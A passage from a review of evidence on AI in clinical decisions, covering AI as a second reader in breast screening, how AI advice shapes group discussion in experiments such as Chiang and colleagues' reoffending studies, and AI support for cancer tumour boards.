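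About one in 26 of the 2,400 women for whom the panels rejected the software's recall had cancer, compared with one in five of the women recalled after arbitration in the AI arm. The panels were evidently good at separating likely cancers from unlikely ones. Accepting every recall from the software would have more than doubled the recall rate, from 39 to about 92 women per 1,000, and caught at most two more cancers per 1,000.

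A general policy of scepticism was therefore reasonable. Whether the panels should have recognised these particular 93 depends on what they could see, and for 84 of them the researchers knew where the cancer was:

- In 36, the software had marked the wrong place.
- In 20, it had marked the cancer but also other areas where there was none.
- In 4, the woman had more than one cancer and the software had marked only one.
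- In 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else.

In the 36 cases, the panel looked where the software pointed and rightly saw no cancer there. The software's recall counts as correct only because the woman had a cancer elsewhere. A recall might still have helped doctors find it, but it might also have led to tests on the wrong spot and false reassurance. The software alone flagged 27% of interval cancers, but it marked the right place in only 16%. The lower figure is a better guide to what a panel could have used.

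The 24 cases with a single correct mark are the best evidence that the panels made mistakes. Even in these cases, the display showed the panels only a box around an area, without a score or any indication of what the software had found. The panels also had older mammograms, which the software lacked. These were available for three-quarters of the 93 women, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. The arbitrators said that the older images had affected their decision in about two-thirds of these women.

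An area that has not changed in three years is usually harmless, so a panel that knows the software never saw the older images has good reason to overrule it. That reasoning probably misled the panel in these women's cases, although the study can't show how often it was right.

The panels seem to have lacked usable evidence more than judgement. The study can't settle this, because it used old images and nobody recalled these women for further tests. Most interval cancers in England are invisible on the earlier mammogram, so for some of the 93, those tests might have found nothing.

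### Would earlier detection have helped these women?

Some of the rejected warnings may also have been correct but not worth acting on. Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused the woman any trouble. She then goes through surgery or radiotherapy for nothing. Eisemann and colleagues raise this possibility about the warnings that German radiologists rejected. Some of those rejections may have missed a chance to find a cancer early, but others may have spared women needless treatment.

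This reply is weak for the 28 interval cancers in the NHS study, since they caused symptoms within three years. It is stronger for the 52 that were found only at the next screening. Some of those would have caused harm, and finding them three years earlier could have been valuable. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them earlier would only have meant unnecessary treatment sooner.

The evidence is mixed on how serious the extra cancers found with AI are. In the third-reader study, all nine of the extra invasive cancers were of a slow-growing type called luminal A. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that this may raise concerns about overdiagnosis. In PRAIM, more than half of the increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are still confined to the milk ducts and may never spread. The 11 extra cancers in Aberdeen look more serious. Seven were invasive cancers of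 grade 2 or 3, and three were high-grade in situ cancers.

The extra cancers found in MASAI's AI group were mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel interprets this as a sign of "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". The AI group also had more triple-negative cancers (16 against 6), which are dangerous to leave untreated, but no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers. But many overdiagnosed cancers are also small and node-negative, so the panel's interpretation is plausible but unproven.

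The trial's totals leave the question open. Counting both interval cancers and those found at screening, the AI group had 420 cancers and the standard screening group had 355. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer. Apart from any due to chance, the 65 extra cancers must be either ones that standard screening would find later or ones that would never have surfaced.

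These totals also explain the trial's sensitivity figures, which Gommers and colleagues report as 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without (262 of 355). Detecting an overdiagnosed cancer raises sensitivity as much as detecting a dangerous one. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but so far there have been only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the rest of the additional cancers were found early, the next screening round should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

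### From reading to arbitration

Replacing the second reader with software halved human readings in the NHS study, but it increased arbitrations by 142% at Centre 1 and 22% at Centre 2. Centre 1 sends only disagreements to arbitration, and the software disagreed with the first reader far more often than the human second reader had. Centre 2 sends every recall to arbitration, even when both readers agree, so it already had many arbitrations.

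Warren and colleagues estimate that the AI arm saved 40% of reading time overall, on the assumption that one arbitration takes as long as five readings. Their own counts give a smaller figure. Let *R* be the number of readings, *A* the number of arbitrations and *w* the time an arbitration takes compared with a reading. The workload of each arm is *R* + *wA*, and the saving is

1 − (*R*_AI + *wA*_AI) / (*R*_human + *wA*_human)

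With *w* = 5, the human arm's workload is 91,204 + 5 × 3,449 = 108,449 units and the AI arm's is 45,602 + 5 × 5,283 = 72,017. The difference is 36,432 units, or 34% of the human arm's workload. The published 40% appears to come from dividing this difference by 91,204, which excludes the human arm's arbitrations.

| | Readings, human arm → AI arm | Arbitrations, human arm → AI arm | Published saving | Saving with all arbitrations counted |
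|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 46,038 → 23,019 | 891 → 2,158 | 36% | 33% |
| Centre 2 | 45,166 → 22,583 | 2,558 → 3,125 | 44% | 34% |
| Both | 91,204 → 45,602 | 3,449 → 5,283 | 40% | 34% |

The 4,354 women whose mammograms the software couldn't read would still need two human readers. Adding their readings to both arms reduces the saving to about 31%, not counting any arbitration of their mammograms.

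That still saves a lot of time, and the saving doesn't depend heavily on the assumed value of *w*. At centre 1, the saving would disappear only if an arbitration took about 18 times as long as a reading.

Managers should worry more about whose time arbitration takes. With arbitration weighted fivefold, it made up 9% of the work at centre 1 in the human arm and 32% in the AI arm. If only a few senior staff arbitrate, they could become a bottleneck while other readers have time to spare. Arbitration is also harder than ordinary reading, and across both arms, 93% of the women whose cases were arbitrated did not have cancer.

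### Choosing a position

For a programme that wants to reduce reading without overloading its panel, MASAI's arrangement has the best evidence. MASAI is the only randomised trial among the five studies, and it followed women long enough to count interval cancers. Its main weakness is that it tested one product in a Swedish programme that recalls very few women. Results from routine use in Denmark also support the arrangement. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that AI-assisted reading there raised detection from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 and cut recalls by about a fifth and reading work by a third. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes in the programme may have contributed.

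A programme that has enough readers and mainly wants to find more cancers could keep its two readers and add an AI check afterwards, as Aberdeen did. It would need to budget for the reviews and extra recalls, and Aberdeen's 11 cancers are a small basis for predicting another programme's results.

Replacing the second reader with AI is a reasonable response to a shortage of readers, but based on the NHS evidence, a programme shouldn't expect it to find cancers earlier. For that, the panel would need more from the software than a box on an image. Warren and colleagues suggest showing the type of abnormality and a confidence value for each mark, reducing the number of false marks, and giving readers feedback on how cases turned out. They also suggest taking older mammograms into account, which the German software already does when they are available. Each centre can also choose a stricter threshold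 to keep the number of arbitrations manageable, though this would remove some correct warnings.

They also suggest recalling women without arbitration when the software's confidence is very high. The Swedish results are a reason for caution. The software put 655 examinations in its extra-high-risk group, and the radiologists cleared about 400 of those women. Automatic recall would have called those 400 back as well, raising total recalls in the AI group by more than a third.

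## How does AI advice change a group's discussion?

In the one experiment that directly compared groups with individuals, the groups followed AI advice more, whether or not the advice was right. A language model that joins the discussion can get people to share more of what they know, but there is little evidence so far that this leads to better decisions. Most of the experiments behind these findings used members of the public, not experts.

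### Three ways a discussion can go wrong

Suppose a consultant, a junior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse meet to decide whether an elderly man can leave hospital. Software rates his risk of returning within a month as low, and the consultant says he can go home. The nurse knows that the patient's wife, who normally gives him his medicines, fell ill yesterday, but nobody has written this in his record.

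Conformity means going along with a view because most of the group or someone senior holds it. The junior doctor may have doubts about sending the man home but keep them to herself. The group then loses an independent opinion, which is much of the reason for meeting. If everyone repeats the first speaker's answer, the group is no more accurate than that speaker. The software's low score adds to the pressure on the junior doctor to agree, while a high score would have given her evidence to cite.

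The nurse's news is unshared information. Psychologists study how groups handle such information with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member's own facts favour one option but all the facts together favour another. Groups doing these tasks tend to discuss what everyone knows, and members tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. An AI summary of the man's record may add to the problem, because it repeats the shared facts and makes them look complete. The same software could help by prompting each member for facts that are not in the record.

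Diffusion of responsibility means that each person puts in less effort because others share the task. Suppose the risk score is wrong because the software used old blood results, and one careful person would notice this 60% of the time. Three equally careful people who check independently would catch the error 94% of the time. If each is half as likely to notice it because she expects the others to check, they would catch it 66% of the time, which is hardly better than one careful person checking alone. Members may also assume that the software has checked its own data. But software could also show the team which test results nobody has opened.

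### Do groups follow AI advice more than individuals do?

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared how groups and individuals predicted reoffending. The 326 participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They read short profiles of real defendants from Florida and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Each profile came with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial tool that several US states have used.

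Ninety-three people worked alone, including 22 the researchers had meant to put in groups. The other 233 formed 92 groups of two or three, which discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed. Nobody recorded a judgement before seeing the AI's prediction.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Followed the AI, all cases | 60% | 73% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 63% | 76% |
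| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |

The difference in accuracy could easily be chance, but the other three differences are statistically significant.

Whether a group's extra reliance on AI does harm depends on how accurate the AI is. The share of correct decisions was 13 percentage points higher for groups than for individuals when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Groups should therefore do better than individuals if the AI is right more than about 54% of the time (15 ÷ 28). COMPAS was right on 57% of the profiles in the experiment, just above that level, which explains why the groups' greater reliance on it made so little difference. If people relied in the same way on an AI that was right 90% of the time, groups would make 72% of decisions correctly and individuals 61%.

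The chat logs give some evidence of how the AI's prediction influenced the groups. The prediction was the first message in every chatroom, and many groups started by saying whether they agreed with it. Some groups used it to settle arguments. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The experiment's rules encouraged this, because a group could not move on until everyone chose the same answer. A panel that decides by majority vote, or can record a dissent, has less need for a tiebreaker.

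Working in a group seemed to help people stand by a correct rejection of the AI's advice. Group members rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5 on average when they rightly overruled the AI, compared with 3.81 for individuals. The two did not differ significantly in confidence for any other combination of right and wrong answers from the AI and the participants.

Groups were also fairer on one measure, as their accuracy varied less with the defendant's race. Individuals predicted correctly for 62% of white defendants and 48% of Black defendants, compared with 59% and 57% for groups. Six other measures of fairness, such as how often people predicted that Black and white defendants would reoffend, showed no significant difference between groups and individuals, so this is weak evidence that groups are fairer in general.

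Chiang and colleagues told participants which decisions had been right and asked them to divide the credit or blame for each on a pie chart. Relative to an equal split, group members took less credit for correct decisions than individuals did and gave the AI more. For wrong decisions, group members and individuals did not differ significantly in how much blame they took or gave the AI. Groups evidently did not use the AI as a scapegoat, at least in this survey. But the survey measured responsibility after the decision, and diffusion of responsibility causes harm earlier, when people decide how carefully to check.

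Groups followed the AI less when their members differed more in how much a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge influenced their individual predictions. However, these groups were no more accurate or fair.

Expert panels may behave differently. These participants were anonymous strangers who knew little about the subject, whereas a radiologist often has good reasons to reject advice and may also be reluctant to contradict a senior colleague in the room.

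### A second human opinion without a discussion

Hearing another person's opinion does not always make people follow an AI more. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which Mechanical Turk workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Each worked alone with an AI's prediction, and some also saw another worker's judgement of the same review.

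In the first experiment, with 428 people, those who always saw a second opinion were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but also more likely to reject it when it was right. Their accuracy did not change significantly, and they took longer. The second experiment, with 516 people, found much the same whether the researchers described the second opinion as a person's or another AI's, and the opinion's content mattered more than its source.

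Chiang's groups relied on the AI more, while people in the film experiments relied on it less. This is probably because the second opinions in the film experiments were independent of the AI, whereas everyone in Chiang's groups had already seen its prediction. Neither team of researchers tested this explanation, but it is a good reason for a panel to collect its members' opinions before they see the AI's output.

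In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once followed wrong advice less often than similar people who had never seen a second opinion, without rejecting more right advice, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. People who ask for help may still differ from those who don't in ways that are hard to measure. For an expert team, calling in a colleague on doubtful cases might work better than adding an opinion to every case.

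### An AI that argues with the group

An AI can play devil's advocate to a whole group as well as to one person. People who take this role are often unconvincing because they do not believe what they are saying. They may also worry about harming their standing with colleagues, a risk that a language model does not face.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with 350 people from the research recruitment site Prolific, who formed 120 groups and again predicted reoffending. This time each member made a prediction before seeing the AI's. The group then discussed the case, and the majority of the members' final predictions became the group's decision.

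The researchers deliberately made the prediction software unreliable for Black defendants with few previous crimes by leaving them out of its training data. In the experiment, it was right on only 37.5% of these cases, compared with 62.5% of the others. Participants had no warning of this because the examples they saw beforehand included no such cases.

A separate language model, GPT-3.5, played devil's advocate. In some groups it argued against the prediction software, and in others against the majority's first view. It either posted three objections at the start or took part throughout, replying only to messages that gave a reason for the view it was supposed to oppose.

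Only one of the four versions, the one that argued against the software's prediction throughout the discussion, made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, probably no more than about seven percentage points, and the confidence interval started just above zero (0.002 to 0.269). With four versions tested, one result this marginal could be luck. The improvement also came mainly from cases like those in the training data. On other cases, where the groups most needed help, any benefit was too uncertain to count on.

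Members of the groups with the best results rated their performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' information as less precise and less useful than members of groups without a devil's advocate did. The researchers suspect that constant argument made the groups uncomfortable. A hospital that judged such a tool by a staff survey might therefore drop a version that worked.

The model's messages also sometimes repeated earlier ones or contained questions about facts that nobody had, and some groups made fun of the model or stopped listening to it. A newer model would probably produce fewer such messages.

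Arguing against the majority did not help significantly in that experiment, but all its members had equal status. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied groups with unequal status in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*. They divided 48 Korean adults into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior earned a bonus. Their instructions also gave them reasons to prefer a safe choice, while the junior had reasons to prefer an ambitious one.

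Each group discussed one business decision without AI and another with it. The decisions were whom to promote and which company to choose as a partner. In the discussion with AI, GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the emerging consensus after about every eight messages.

Participants were more satisfied with the discussion and its result when the AI took part. Juniors' satisfaction with the result rose from 4.1 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale, and seniors' from 5.7 to 6.2. Juniors' average rating of how safe they felt speaking up rose from 3.7 to 4.1, but this increase was not statistically significant and could be chance, since there were only 12 juniors. Their rating also stayed far below the seniors' 6.2. The tasks had no correct answer, so the higher satisfaction is not evidence that the groups made better choices.

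*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that lets a junior member send an objection privately to a language model, which rewrites it and posts it as an AI comment. This would protect her from blame if nobody guessed the source, which is hard to ensure in a group of four. The system would also hide why the objection deserves attention. The group could easily dismiss "Has anyone checked who gives him his medicines?" as a routine question if it came from software, but not if it came from the nurse who spoke to the patient's wife. If the nurse then made the same point herself, the group might count her opinion twice.

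### An AI that asks for what is missing

A facilitator runs the discussion without arguing for any option. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested a language model in this role with a hidden profile task. The 1,475 participants, all US residents recruited through Prolific, formed 281 groups of five. Each group had ten minutes in a chatroom to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event.

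There were 30 facts about the cities. With one point for each advantage and minus one for each disadvantage, the best city scored 6 and the second-best scored 2. But the researchers distributed the facts so that every member's list made the second-best city look best. A group could discover which city was actually best only by pooling its members' facts.

Some groups had no help, some saw a message asking them to share what they knew, and others had a facilitator, which was either a sixth participant or GPT-4o. Neither kind of facilitator knew any facts about the cities. Both had instructions to make sure everyone contributed and to keep track of the pros and cons.

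Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, against 39% of those without help. One reason may be that GPT-4o addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, while the human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, so the experiment does not show that GPT-4o would outperform a trained professional.

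The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. Of the groups with GPT-4o, 23% chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without help, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o increased how much group members took part, but they did not feel that they had contributed more or had more influence.

Most groups with GPT-4o had enough information to choose correctly. If they had added up the advantages and disadvantages that members mentioned, 63% would have chosen the best city, compared with 60% of groups without help. The extra facts therefore barely changed which city the evidence favoured. The groups' choices were also much more closely related to what they said about the rival city, which everyone had initially favoured, than to what they said about the best city.

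Getting facts into the discussion is therefore not enough. A team could also ask each member to score every option after the discussion and before anyone proposes a decision. The experiment did not test this, and adding up points would be a poor method for many expert decisions. For the man in hospital, for example, having nobody to give him his medicines may outweigh everything in his favour.

### When a "team" is one person and an AI

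Many studies of "human-AI teams" cannot help with these problems because they include only one person. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers in full to find out who had worked with whom. In 27 the "team" was one person and one AI, and in 23 several people worked together as peers. The rest included studies of workplaces and classrooms, reviews, and papers that did not make the arrangement clear. They chose the papers for variety, so these numbers do not show how common each type is in the field.

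The papers' terms do not reliably distinguish studies of teams from studies of one person using an AI. Of the 27 papers about one person and one AI, 14 described their results with terms such as "teamwork" or "team performance". In one well-known kind of experiment, endoscopists (doctors who examine the gut with a camera) judge videos with and without AI. These experiments can show whether AI advice helps an endoscopist, but not whether a junior endoscopist would contradict a senior one. Someone who pooled them could conclude that AI improves clinical teamwork without any evidence about teams.

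Even among real groups, findings from one may not apply to another. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, found five types of team in 53 experimental papers. In one paper, a person worked with face-recognition software to control entry to a building, while in another, two people and an AI flew a photography mission.

A simulation by Bienefeld and colleagues (2023) is closer to the hospital meeting. According to Shi and colleagues, physicians and nurses worked in four-person intensive-care teams with an AI agent. The study examined speaking up and transactive memory, a team's shared knowledge of who knows what. Research on human teams has linked this knowledge to performance. A nurse's observation cannot help a patient if she keeps it to herself, and a doctor with a question about a drug has to know whom to ask.

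An AI agent is another source of information that the team has to understand. If the doctors wrongly believe it has checked for drug interactions, they may not ask the pharmacist, and the pharmacist may see no reason to raise the subject. The team would then be worse off than if it had no AI. An experiment with one doctor can't reveal this kind of failure, because the doctor has no pharmacist to consult.

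The audit also found that only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI output, for example whether one member saw it privately or the whole group shared it.

### When should a meeting see the AI output?

None of these experiments compared different times for showing a group the AI output, so the choice of timing has to be based on the three mechanisms and on what happens when individuals see advice before or after judging a case.

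| When members see the output | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the meeting | They have time to check it against the record | They arrive with the same answer and mistake this for independent agreement |
| At the start | Everyone begins with the same information, and the meeting is short | The output becomes the first opinion, and the group discusses the AI instead of the case |
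| After they have given their views | The team keeps independent opinions and can see what the AI changed | They defend positions that they have already taken in public |
| When the chair decides | The chair can use it to ask questions without influencing everyone at once | The chair's authority adds to the AI's, and nobody else can check the output |

For important decisions, the best default is to show the AI's output after members have privately written down their views. If they speak in turn instead, later speakers may follow the first. Writing also makes it easier for members to change their minds, since nobody has had to defend a position aloud.

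In the hospital meeting, each person would write "home" or "stay" with a reason, and one fact that the others might not know. The chair would read these out, the consultant's last. The software's low risk score would appear only after that, with the data behind it. By then everyone would have heard about the man's wife and could see that the score did not account for her. One named person would check the software's data, and everyone would record a final view before the chair announced a decision.

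Chiang and colleagues used a similar order in their devil's advocate experiment, so it is workable at least in an online chat. But every group used it, so the results can't show whether it improved decisions.

When the AI's output is too long to check in a meeting, such as a ten-page summary of a patient's history, it makes sense to send it to members beforehand. They can still record a first view from the original documents before they open the summary. If they don't have time to read those documents, the chair should not count their agreement with the summary as independent support for it.

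Showing the AI's output at the start suits urgent cases, where a delay could do more harm than anchoring. It is also reasonable for routine cases if the team has already checked that the AI is more accurate than its members on such cases.

If only the chair sees the AI's output at first, this works best when the chair uses it to ask questions without revealing the recommendation. "Does anyone know how he manages at home?" invites the nurse to speak, while "The software recommends discharging him" may discourage the nurse from speaking. The chair should still show everyone the output before the final decision. Otherwise the rest of the team will share responsibility for advice they never had a chance to check.

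## What has AI added to tumour boards?

AI has helped some tumour boards follow guidelines and notice gaps in case files, and has occasionally led a board to change a treatment plan. No study appears to have shown that patients do better because their board saw AI output. Most research measures only how often the AI and the board choose the same treatment.

### How a board agrees on a plan

Dogan, Bartin and colleagues (2025), in *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards*, describe the tumour board at a hospital in Van, in eastern Turkey. Its members are surgeons, pathologists, radiologists and specialists in nuclear medicine, cancer drugs and radiotherapy. The patient's doctor sends them the case a week ahead. At the meeting, they go through the patient's symptoms, other illnesses, general fitness, blood results and pathology report, while the radiologists project the scans and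 re-examine them. They then talk until they agree on a plan, such as operating, giving drugs first to shrink the tumour, or ordering another test.

Often nobody finds out whether a tumour board's plan was the best one. In breast screening, further tests or a later cancer usually show who was right. But a patient who relapses two years after surgery might have relapsed after radiotherapy too, and one who does well might have done just as well with less treatment. Clinical trials show which treatment works better on average, but many of the patients a board discusses are older or sicker than the people in those trials.

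### What agreement can hide

Without a known correct answer, researchers usually measure concordance, the share of cases in which the AI output matches the board's decision. This is easy to do because a hospital can run old cases through a model and compare the results with its records. However, concordance does not show whether the AI or the board is right.

Suppose a board chooses the best treatment for 85 patients out of 100, and an AI agrees with the board on 90. The AI could be right for as many as 95 patients, if it is right in all ten disagreements, or as few as 75, if the board is right in all ten. In general, if the board is right with probability *b* and concordance is *c*, the AI's accuracy can lie anywhere between *b* − (1 − *c*) and *b* + (1 − *c*). Even in the best case here, the board and the AI are both wrong about the same five patients, and all five count as successes when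 the AI is judged by concordance. Such shared errors are likely when the board and the AI rely on the same guideline and the same incomplete file.

Low concordance can be just as misleading. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence for Decision Making in Thoracic Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards* (Zabaleta, Aguinagalde and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient for whom the AI recommended surgery and the board chose radiotherapy. According to the notes, the patient was tired of tests and did not want much more done. The case counts as a mismatch, although surgery might have been reasonable for someone with the same tumour and different wishes.

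An AI and a tumour board can recommend different plans that are both acceptable. *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* (Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis, 2026) reviews work by Chatziisaak and colleagues, who compared ChatGPT with a board on 100 patients with bowel cancer. Both plans followed the German guideline in 70% of the cases where the two partly disagreed about treatment before surgery.

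Two boards may also disagree with each other. If they agree on only 70% of cases, an AI that matches one of them 70% of the time agrees with it as often as the other board does. TrialX's *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Tumour Boards for Oncology Treatment Recommendations* describes a planned benchmark in which two boards for each type of cancer and five language models will judge the same invented cases. This should help show whether the models disagree with the boards more than the boards disagree with each other.

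Published figures don't always use the same measure either. Dogan and colleagues report 76.4% concordance between their board and ChatGPT in 100 patients, but that figure is really Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The board and ChatGPT would have agreed on about 32% of patients by chance, given how often each chose each option. A kappa of 0.764 therefore means they agreed on 84 of the 100 patients.

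### Why concordance runs from 23% to 99%

*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies covering 23,158 patients. Concordance between the AI systems and what they were compared with ranged from 23.2% to 99%. Some studies compared the systems with ordinary practice or guidelines instead of a tumour board. The systems varied from decision trees that follow a written guideline to general chatbots.

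The 99% came from a decision tree for prostate cancer, and it includes cases where the board chose something the software listed only "for consideration". Concordance also depends partly on how routine a board's cases are. In general, systems agreed with boards most when a guideline clearly covered the case. They agreed less when patients were old or frail, refused a treatment or joined a clinical trial, when test results were missing, and when the hospital could not obtain or afford a drug. Advanced cancer lowered agreement in many studies but raised it in some, especially for lung cancer. In one study of a decision-tree tool called Oncoguide, 92% of the disagreements were in cases where the guideline had no recommendation.

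Studies of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which make up 26 of the 59, show how such figures can mislead. Watson drew on US guidelines and the expertise of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, and ranked treatments as recommended, for consideration or not recommended. Tian, Liu and colleagues wrote in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (2020) that it had "been proven to be useful" for decisions about breast and lung cancer. But in South Korea, its concordance with a board on advanced bowel cancer fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after insurance began to cover newer biological drugs. Doctors started using those drugs, while Watson continued to recommend older chemotherapy. In an Indian study of breast cancer that Dogan and colleagues cite, the board's decisions were older than Watson's recommendations. Concordance rose from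 73% to 93% when the board blindly reviewed the cases on which it and Watson had disagreed. Some of that rise reflects newer medical knowledge, but concordance could not have fallen, because the board reviewed only the disagreements.

### Preparing the case file

A tumour board can use AI to prepare the case file, check a plan against guidelines or recommend a treatment, and the evidence differs for each use.

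Before a meeting, somebody has to summarise the patient's history, past treatments and current problem. According to *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, software that gathered scattered records significantly reduced preparation time for prostate cancer cases. *Large Language Models in Cancer Imaging* describes an assistant for cervical cancer that correctly staged 94–98% of cases. It also flagged cases in which tests gave conflicting results, which helps a board decide where to spend its time. The assistant was a proof of concept, so these results don't show that meetings improved.

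The quality of the file also limits any advice based on it. Zabaleta and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a Spanish guideline and the written summaries of 52 patients with known or suspected lung cancer. For each patient, the model chose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy, chemotherapy with radiotherapy, and follow-up. Nineteen of the summaries did not give the cancer's stage, meaning how far it had spread. The model chose the same option as the board for 63% of patients with the original summaries, and for 75% (39 of 52) after the researchers added the missing stages.

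That is a gain of about six patients. Part of it may be chance, because GPT-3.5 did not always give the same answer when the researchers repeated a case. The model still disagreed with the board on 13 patients, so the missing stage was not the only problem.

In one mismatch, the patient had two spots in the lung. The board judged one benign, but the summary did not make this clear, and the model treated it as cancer. The board had the scans, whereas the model had only text. *Clinical AI in Radiology* notes the same limitation in another comparison, of ChatGPT-4o with a board on 102 patients.

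The most lasting benefit of the lung study may have been better records at the hospital. The board had discussed the stage of every cancer but had not always written it down, and it now records the stage for every patient.

A fuller summary can also contain most of the answer. Nikitaras and colleagues describe a comparison of 30 patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver. The AI agreed with the board on 20 patients, and on 28 when the researchers told it whether surgeons could remove the tumours. Deciding that is a large part of the board's job, so much of the improvement came from human judgement. A hospital testing a model should check which of the board's conclusions are already in the summary.

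### Checking a plan against guidelines

French breast cancer boards provide some of the best evidence that software can change a board's decisions. Wu and colleagues report that the share of decisions that followed guidelines rose from 79.2% to 93.4% after the boards began using OncoDoc2, a decision tree built to promote those guidelines. The study compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. It also doesn't show that patients' health improved.

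Software can also catch things a busy board misses. In a British study of 1,056 patients with breast cancer, a system called MATE identified 61% more patients eligible for clinical trials than the board did. The board can verify such a suggestion quickly by reading the trial's entry criteria.

These systems need complete data and regular updates. In a study of Oncoguide at several hospitals, researchers had to exclude 16.6% of cases because the files lacked enough information. In other cases the board had a good reason to depart from the guideline, such as another serious illness. A sensible use of such software is therefore to request and record the board's reason whenever its plan departs from the guideline, so that the board can tell a deliberate exception from an oversight.

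### Recommending a treatment

The evidence is weakest for language models that recommend a treatment. Wu and colleagues found 15 studies of them. Most had 100 patients or fewer, and many tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now old. Newer models do not necessarily agree with boards more often. In the largest comparison that Nikitaras and colleagues review, three more recent models matched a board on 62.5% to 65.4% of 1,423 bowel cancer cases.

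Some researchers asked experts whether the AI's or the board's plan was better, which is more informative than counting how often the plans matched. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a blinded study of 106 patients at a hospital in Hyderabad, India, using GPT-4 or GPT-5. The AI's and the board's plans agreed fully on 54.7% of the main questions and partly on 33%. Where the plans partly agreed, the evaluators preferred the AI's in about 21 cases and the board's in about 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT-4o) in Supporting Tumor Board Decisions*, which covers the 102 patients mentioned above, both raters favoured the board's plans.

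Models that perform well on average can still make a few dangerous recommendations. A systematic review, *The utility of large language models in oncological multidisciplinary team meetings*, reports problems including overtreatment of frail patients and occasional life-threatening advice.

In Ukraine, Ivashchuk and Hovornyan (2026) studied whether AI could replace the tumour board in *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*. Their system converts the guideline and the patient's data into a structured form, then uses a language model to propose a plan and then to check it against the guideline. Plans that score below 80% on the check are withheld. The study covered 728 patients at four cancer hospitals and compared three ways of planning treatment for 579 of them.

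| | Board alone | AI alone | Board with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at the start | 226 | 206 | 147 |
| Average preparation time | 21.3 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 26.9 minutes |
| Average decision time | 15.6 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 4.9 minutes |
| Treatment plan changed within six months | 51 of 203 (25%) | 45 of 197 (23%) | 20 of 129 (16%) |

Plans made by a board with AI changed least, but this doesn't show that they were better. Doctors may change a plan because it was wrong, or because a new scan gives them a good reason to. By this measure, a bad plan that nobody revises counts as a success. The board also had to reconsider every case where it disagreed with the AI, and that second discussion might have helped without any AI.

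The paper does not describe any random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. The study included only newly diagnosed patients aged 20 to 60, with an average age of 37.6, and excluded anyone with a moderate or severe additional illness. Most people with lung or prostate cancer are much older, and disagreements between AI and boards tend to involve older, sicker patients. The paper also gives a total of 29.2 minutes for a board with AI, but the preparation and decision times it reports add up to 31.8. Using the higher figure would reduce the time saved, compared with a board alone, from 21% to 14%.

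Ivashchuk and Hovornyan conclude that AI cannot replace the board, but they see more promise in it for doctors who have no board to consult. For the other 149 patients, 37 surgeons, gynaecologists and family doctors at general and rural hospitals used the AI to make plans. After six months, about two-thirds of the doctors still taking part said they could decide on a plan within 30 minutes, which none had managed before. But faster decisions and good ratings from the doctors do not show that the plans were right.

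### When a live board sees the output

A few boards have looked at AI output while they could still change a real patient's plan. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, tested two small language models on 17 patients in Mainz, Germany. The models ran on an ordinary laptop, so no patient data had to leave the hospital. The board first reached its own decision, then saw both models' recommendations. The ethics committee required this order and allowed the board to change its decision only if the AI had raised something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

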